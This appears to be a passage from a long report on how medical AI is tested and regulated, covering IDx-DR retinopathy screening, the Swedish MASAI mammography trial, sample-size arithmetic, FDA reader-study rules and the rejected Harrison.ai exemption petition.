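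Manufacturers of mammography software had to estimate how radiologists would respond to its marks. IDx-DR's result is the referral decision, so no reader can dismiss a correct finding or be less careful because a machine is also checking, and a clinic's referrals are as accurate as the system is in that clinic. The trial also took place in the kind of clinic that would buy the system, with the kind of staff who would operate it.

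An almost identical version of the system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory collection of images, ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to less skilled photography and partly to a stricter reference standard, since the Wisconsin photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina.

A prospective trial was also much easier to run for retinopathy than for breast cancer. Some participants came from a recruitment drive aimed at people with poorly controlled diabetes, but even among the other 500, about one in five had more than mild retinopathy. A mammography trial would need some 40,000 women to collect as many cases as the retinopathy trial found in 819 people. Because the disease is so common, most referrals were correct (173 of 238).

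Accuracy in later use has varied with the definition of disease. The review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (2025) describes a test in a Dutch diabetes programme in which IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% on one grading scale and 68% on another, probably because the scales set different thresholds for referral. EyeArt, a rival that the FDA cleared in 2020, has a reported sensitivity of 96% and specificity of 88%, according to *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* (2025).

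### Slow adoption

Diabetic retinopathy and coronary artery disease were the only conditions for which a medical AI had more than 10,000 US insurance claims from 2015 to mid-2023. Retinal screening was therefore among the most used medical AI in the country, but its use was still tiny compared with the 5.2 million mammography CAD examinations that Medicare paid for in 2008 alone.

A study in *JAMA Ophthalmology* searched the records of more than 107 million patients at 62 healthcare organisations for the billing code for AI retinal screening (Sylvia, 2024, *AI imaging helps enhance early diabetic retinopathy detection and improve patient outcomes*). Fewer than 5% of the patients with diabetes had any retinal imaging for the disease, and AI accounted for very little of it, according to Ophthalmology Times. That figure probably excludes many examinations by independent eye doctors, whose records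 would not be in the database. The manufacturer reports wider use, with more than 1,000 clinics using IDx-DR, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026).

IDx-DR met its targets in a realistic trial, but most of the people it could help have never been offered it. Its low use therefore does not mean that it failed clinically the way mammography CAD did.

Payment explains part of the delay. The billing code took effect in January 2021, nearly three years after authorisation, and at first each regional Medicare contractor set its own price. Several paid $54.51, but the contractor for Kentucky and Ohio set a different price from what eye doctors had recommended, the American Academy of Ophthalmology reported. A national rate followed in 2022, according to Digital Diagnostics. Mammography CAD spread quickly after a similar wait for payment, so payment cannot explain all of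 the delay.

The larger difference is that radiology departments ran CAD on mammograms they were already taking, while a family doctor's clinic has to buy a retinal camera, train someone to use it and find time for an extra procedure. Suppose a clinic has 500 patients with diabetes and half are due an eye examination. At $54.51 each, screening all 250 would bring in about $13,600 a year to cover the camera, software and staff. Primary care clinics were slow to take up retinal photography even when people read the images. Retinal Physician reported only 33,392 remote screenings by providers outside eye care in a national claims database in 2020, when Medicare paid about $16 or $37 per screening.

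Photography has proved manageable. In the 2018 trial, 23.6% of participants needed eye drops before the system could give a result, and drops can lengthen a visit by up to half an hour. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) reported that in a more recent primary care programme, 93.6% of screenings succeeded and only 1.56% of patients needed drops. The programme referred 27.2% of patients to an eye specialist. The cost per diagnosed case was about 52% lower than with ordinary referral, but most of the saving went to patients and caregivers, through less travel and time off work, and little went to the clinic that pays for the camera.

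### Whether more patients complete the examination

An eye test during an ordinary visit should reach people who never get to an eye doctor. The ACCESS trial, which Wolf and colleagues published in 2024, tested this with 164 children and young adults with diabetes at an academic clinic. The researchers randomly assigned them to an immediate AI eye examination or a referral with advice on why the examination mattered. Within six months, all 81 people in the AI group had completed an examination, compared with 22% of the referral group.

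The 100% follows almost automatically from doing the test while the patient is in the building. The follow-up rate is more informative. Twenty-five of the 81 had an abnormal result, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye specialist. That is much better than 22%, but the other nine young people did not see the specialist they needed, so the examination made no difference to their care.

England's national screening programme, which began in 2003, reached most of the people it invited without relying on AI. By 2017–18 it was photographing the eyes of 2.2 million people a year, with 82.7% of those invited taking part and people grading the images, according to Retinal Physician. In a programme like that, AI would save graders' time instead of bringing in new patients. Researchers in Spain compared results before and after a system called NaIA-RD was introduced, among more than 42,000 patients whose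 photographs family doctors were already reading. The doctors' sensitivity improved, and letting the software read alone would have cut their workload to less than a quarter without missing any sight-threatening disease.

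## How later trials and rules test for benefit

Software that advises a radiologist about a rare cancer is much harder to test than IDx-DR. The table lists the six main ways researchers test such software, starting with those that cover the fewest steps from the software's mark to the patient's benefit.

| Kind of study | What it can show | What it leaves open | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone on stored images | How often the software marks known cancers and healthy tissue | What a reader does with the marks | A few hundred cancers |
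| Readers with and without the software on an enriched test set | Whether the marks change readers' decisions, for better or worse | How the same readers behave when cancer is rare | 10 to 20 readers, a few hundred cases |
| Sequential reading in a clinic | How many recalls and cancers the marks add | Whether the first reading was as careful as usual | About 50,000 women |
| Before-and-after comparison of clinics | What happens in ordinary practice | Whether something else changed at the same time | Hundreds of thousands of women |
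| Randomised trial that counts cancers found | Whether the software itself raises detection | Whether finding the extra cancers helped anyone | 90,000 to 800,000 women, depending on the gain |
| Randomised trial that counts interval cancers or deaths | Whether women are better off | Whether the next version of the software does as well | Often more than a million women |

Studies lower in the table are not always more reliable. For example, a before-and-after comparison covers more than a sequential study but isolates the software's effect less well.

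Tests on stored images are inexpensive, and they can catch an update that has made the software worse. But most of the cancers in an archive are ones that radiologists found. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of Transpara, an AI system for mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the figures were 44.5% for the newer version and 45.0% for the older one. The update brought the software closer to the radiologists' judgement but did not make it better at picking out the cancers they had missed.

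Accuracy on stored images also varies from place to place. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, reports an average of about 0.89 for AI alone, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A new programme would plausibly score between 0.73 and 0.96.

The size of a randomised trial depends heavily on how common the disease is. In colonoscopy, 685 patients were enough to show that AI raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). The gain came mostly from small adenomas, which are the least likely to become cancer soon. Neither that trial nor a similar one with 1,058 patients measured bowel cancer or deaths.

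### Sweden's MASAI trial

The most informative trial of AI in mammography so far is MASAI, which ran in Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the Transpara software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

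Using AI in mammogram screening cut the number of screen readings by 44%, from two per woman to about 1.1, so roughly one mammogram in nine must have gone to a second radiologist. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it (ratio 1.29, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). In an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, 1.5% of women in each group, with and without AI, had a false alarm.

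The trial's main outcome was interval cancers over the following two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The rate was 12% lower with AI (ratio 0.88, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41).

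The researchers designed the trial to show only that AI was not much worse, and decided in advance to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, just inside that limit. That increase would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 3,200 women. A programme short of radiologists might well accept that risk in return for 44% fewer readings, particularly since the best estimate is a small reduction in interval cancers.

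Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5% (p = 0.031), while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. But sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if interval cancers do not fall. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 and only detection had risen, sensitivity would still have reached about 78%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, whether or not those cancers would ever have caused harm.

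For every seven extra cancers that radiologists found with AI, about one fewer interval cancer occurred. The other six were probably a mixture of cancers that the next screen would have caught and cancers that would never have become dangerous. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes a favourable view because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but some small invasive cancers grow very slowly, and none of the MASAI papers measured overdiagnosis or deaths.

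The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Fewer were invasive (75 versus 89), fewer were larger than 2 cm or more advanced (38 versus 48), and fewer belonged to the faster-growing subtypes (43 versus 59). Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in faster-growing subtypes about one time in nine.

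Nishikawa's objection to before-and-after studies also applies to the 29% gain in detection, so the gain should shrink if a programme keeps using the software. Interval cancers are a better measure of benefit because any reduction in them would recur in every round.

### How many women it takes to count interval cancers

MASAI was large enough to measure detection but far too small to show a 12% fall in interval cancers. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two small rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

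7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. With MASAI's detection rates of 0.0050 and 0.0064, that is about 46,000 women per group, and the trial had 53,000. With its interval cancer rates of 0.00176 and 0.00155, it is about 590,000 per group, eleven times as many as took part.

Better reading can prevent only some interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even in hindsight, radiologists saw nothing abnormal in 82 cases (68.9%). If the same share held in Sweden, perfect reading by radiologists would prevent about 0.55 of the 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women. A trial would need about 78,000 women per group to detect even that reduction. Software could prevent more if it picks up signs that people cannot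 see.

Trials that measure deaths take longer. Suppose that 3 in 1,000 screened women die of breast cancer within ten years and that AI prevents a tenth of those deaths. By the formula, a trial would need about 500,000 women per group and ten years of follow-up to detect the difference. The software might be out of date by then, since the software tested in MASAI already has a newer version.

### Why the result may not carry over to the United States

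In MASAI's comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is rare in the United States. One radiologist with AI, plus a second for the riskiest mammograms, did about as well as two without it. An American facility would need to know how much AI helps one radiologist working alone, which the trial did not measure. Gilbert's 2008 trial of the older software did not measure this either.

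An American facility that copied the Swedish protocol would not get the labour saving either, because its readings would rise from one per woman to about 1.1. A facility could use the marks alone and skip the second reader, but MASAI did not test this, and its results cannot separate the effect of the marks from that of the sorting.

Swedish radiologists also recalled only about 2% of women, even fewer than the British readers in Gilbert's trial, so the software's marks could prompt more useful recalls. American radiologists, who recall far more women, might benefit more from software that helps them dismiss harmless findings.

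*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* notes that the evidence for higher detection comes from one randomised trial of one AI system in one country. It recommends that a second health system repeat the trial.

### Other recent studies

The GEMINI study in Aberdeen tested AI as an extra check after two human readers had finished. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 10,889 women, the software flagged for recall 1,345 whom the readers had not recalled. Readers looked again at those mammograms, usually for less than 30 seconds, and recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. This added 10.4% to the 106 cancers found by routine reading. The software flagged about 122 women for each extra cancer found, somewhat more than in the Swedish and German studies that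 also added AI to two readers.

The rest of GEMINI was a simulation. The researchers calculated that readings would fall by up to 31% if the software replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman was healthy, and the extra check stayed in place. This assumes the first reader would work just as carefully knowing that no colleague would look afterwards, which De Vries and colleagues acknowledge a simulation cannot test. They do not yet have the three-year count of interval cancers. They also suspect the human readers did unusually well because they knew about the study, a problem that also affected the sequential studies of older software.

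Denmark's Capital Region uses AI in its routine screening programme. According to de Vries and colleagues, cancer detection there rose by 1 per 1,000 women, recalls fell by 20.5% and reading workload fell by 33.5%. These changes are large, but they come from a before-and-after comparison. A one-time rise in detection could explain the extra cancers more easily than the fall in recalls.

The researchers behind *ScreenTrustMRI* chose an outcome closer to patients' interests without enrolling a million people. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, they used AI to select women whose risk scores were in the top 6.9% even though radiologists had called their mammograms normal. They randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to either MRI or no MRI. The main outcome is advanced cancer within 27 months, which covers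 interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 mm and cancers that have reached the lymph nodes. Selecting high-risk women and combining several bad outcomes produces many more events per woman enrolled. However, the trial tests MRI for women the software selects, so a good result would not show that the software helps radiologists read mammograms.

### What FDA asks of reader studies

The FDA's 2020 order, which moved mammography CAD to the 510(k) route, requires evidence that readers perform better with the device. This evidence is in one respect more relevant than the evidence behind the approvals of 1998 to 2002. The order also requires a test set with enough cases from important patient groups and a label that describes situations in which the software may fail.

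FDA justified the move more on safety than on benefit. In its 2018 proposal, it argued that these devices had a safety record like that of similar software already in the lighter class, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. FDA did not mention Fenton's or Lehman's studies in the final order, though both had been published by then. It also rejected a commenter's requests for periodic retraining of radiologists and quality checks at facilities, arguing that its labeling and manufacturing rules were enough.

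FDA's nonbinding *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers how to run the reader studies. It lists a field test in real clinics as one option, but notes that this may require too many patients if the disease is rare. The alternatives are a reader study on an enriched test set or a "stress test" that uses harder cases than clinics usually see. According to the guidance, enrichment "will likely alter reader performance."

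The recommended design depends on when the radiologist sees the software's marks. If the marks appear only after an ordinary reading, both readings can take place in one session, but this design has the same weakness as ROSE-2. If the marks appear from the start, readers judge the cases in two sessions at least four weeks apart. This second design can detect losses like the one Taplin found on unmarked cancers, provided the case set includes enough cancers that the software misses.

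FDA recommends that the main result measure how well readers' ratings separate cancer from healthy tissue, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary results. Ratings can improve without changing any decision about whom to recall, so the secondary results are a better guide to what would happen to patients.

The old mammography software would probably have had difficulty passing a reader study of this kind. Cole's study found no significant improvement with either Second Look or the ImageChecker. But Nishikawa's experiment found a gain, so the outcome might have depended on the cases and readers the manufacturer chose.

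### The petition to skip review

Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes AI for chest X-rays and brain scans, asked FDA in October 2025 to exempt some new products from 510(k) review. FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025) describes the proposal, which covered software that marks suspicious places, assesses findings, or does both, and software that moves urgent scans up the queue. A company that already had clearance for a related product could sell a new one without review if it monitored the new product after sale and trained its users. Existing rules on testing would still apply, but FDA would no longer check the results before sale.

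Harrison.ai bases its case on the harm caused by delay. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, it argues that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, which could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. It says radiologists in other countries can use software that looks for more than 100 findings at once, while its own nine American clearances cover 13 uses. A separate reader study for each finding would be slow and expensive. Patients are also harmed when a diagnosis is missed because nobody reads an X-ray until the next day, and a rule based only on the risks of new software doesn't account for that harm.

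FDA refused on 1 April 2026. Under the law, the petition would have succeeded automatically if the agency had not answered within 180 days, which would have run out around 20 April. Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the exemption, according to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, who gives the agency's main reasons:

- A clearance for one product does not show that the manufacturer can develop and test a different one. Among the devices FDA had cleared under one CAD category over several years, it had put every application on hold first, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests. Many of those manufacturers already had authorisation for another CAD product.
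- Testing software that finds abnormalities requires different methods from testing software that rates an abnormality the radiologist has already found.
- The petition gave FDA no way to evaluate each manufacturer's plan for monitoring after sale.
- Radiologists cannot reliably notice when the software has become worse. With a screening mammogram, they often cannot tell a correct mark from a false one without a biopsy.

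Some readers in the City University experiment did not notice that the software was failing, which supports the last point. A cancer the software does not mark is even harder to notice than a false mark, because it may not come to light for a year or more.

FDA also concluded that it had no legal power to grant the exemption, Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *This Week at FDA*. The agency suggested that manufacturers instead get advance agreement for planned updates, so that they need not file a new application for each one. Harrison.ai welcomed the suggestion but replied that it leaves the main obstacle in place. The company sees the universal holds as a sign that FDA's evidence requirements should be reconsidered. The holds could mean either that manufacturers test badly or that FDA's expectations are unclear.

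Harrison.ai now supports a proposal to replace reader studies with tests of the software alone as the main evidence, arguing that clinicians routinely check what AI recommends. In its comments on the petition, the American College of Radiology (2026) similarly wrote that reader studies may matter less if use of the software is restricted to people qualified to read images unaided.

The evidence on CAD is a strong argument against testing only the software. The radiologists in Cole's study were qualified, but their detection barely improved with software that found far more of the cancers than they did. A test of the software alone would not have shown this. Such a test is more reasonable for software whose output needs little interpretation, or for an update to a product that has already improved readers' performance.

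### How much evidence authorised devices have

Two surveys have counted the studies behind the AI devices that FDA has authorised. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public documents for 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, of which 97.1% came through the 510(k) route:

| What the documents report | Devices |
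|---|---|
| A clinical performance study | 505 (55.9%) |
| of which randomised | 12 |
| of which prospective but not randomised | 41 |
| of which retrospective | 193 |
| of which no design given | 259 |
| No such study | 218 (24.1%) |
| No information either way | 180 (19.9%) |

Only 53 of the 903, or about 6%, reported a study that followed patients forward in time. Some of the 259 studies without a stated design may also have followed patients this way.

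In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that the devices benefit patients. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025 to registered trials, and only three of those had trials whose main outcome was something like death, serious illness or daily functioning. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices, but only three of these were linked to trials.

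The count of trials is probably too low. The researchers found trials through links on FDA's own summary pages, which would miss trials that hospitals or universities ran later. None of the 34 trials they list took place solely in one country outside the United States, although one has no location. MASAI, a Swedish trial of software that FDA has cleared, therefore seems to be missing. Many of the devices also do tasks such as measuring organs or sharpening images, for which nobody would expect a trial that counts deaths. Even if several missing trials were added, the share of devices with evidence about patients would remain tiny.

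Abulibdeh and colleagues blame the 510(k) route partly because a new device can rely on the weak evidence for the older one it resembles. The requirement to show better reader performance limits this problem for mammography software, but it does not measure patient outcomes.

### Monitoring after sale

The FDA has changed its position on monitoring. In 2020 it declined to require data from clinical use for mammography CAD, partly because it had seen no signs of problems. In 2026 it cited the limitations of monitoring after sale as a reason to keep reviewing devices before sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The second position is easier to defend, because existing monitoring finds faulty products much more readily than useless ones.

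In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that companies had recalled (withdrawn or corrected) 43 of the same 903 devices, half of them within about 15 months of authorisation. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical study and 7.8% for those without one. Part of that gap may reflect the type of device, since products that combine hardware and software had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the link between missing study information and recalls could have been due to chance.

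Judged by recalls, the old mammography software had an excellent record, although nobody had shown that it helped patients. FDA's 2020 order mentions only one product recall, which happened because a company had distributed a device without approval.

GEMINI shows how much can go wrong even under close supervision, and an ordinary clinic would be less likely to notice such problems. An old coding error kept the mammograms of 4,992 women, 29% of those in the study, from reaching the AI. The researchers froze updates to the mammography machines because earlier work had shown that updates could change the AI's results. The vendor recommended recalibrating the AI before the study began, but there was no time. The AI then flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in an earlier test at the same site.

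A single clinic also sees too few cancers to tell whether its software still works. A clinic that reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year sees about 25 women with cancer. If sensitivity fell from 87% to 77%, the clinic would miss about six cancers a year instead of three, a difference that often occurs by chance. According to the American College of Radiology, nobody pays American radiology practices specifically to check their software's performance, and small practices may not be able to afford it.

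The college runs a national registry that pools results from many sites, which would make a drop in accuracy easier to see. It recommended that FDA require manufacturers and clinics to participate if the agency granted Harrison.ai's petition. FDA refused the petition, so the requirement never took effect. To measure missed cancers, such a registry would also need to follow women after a normal result, as MASAI did for two years.
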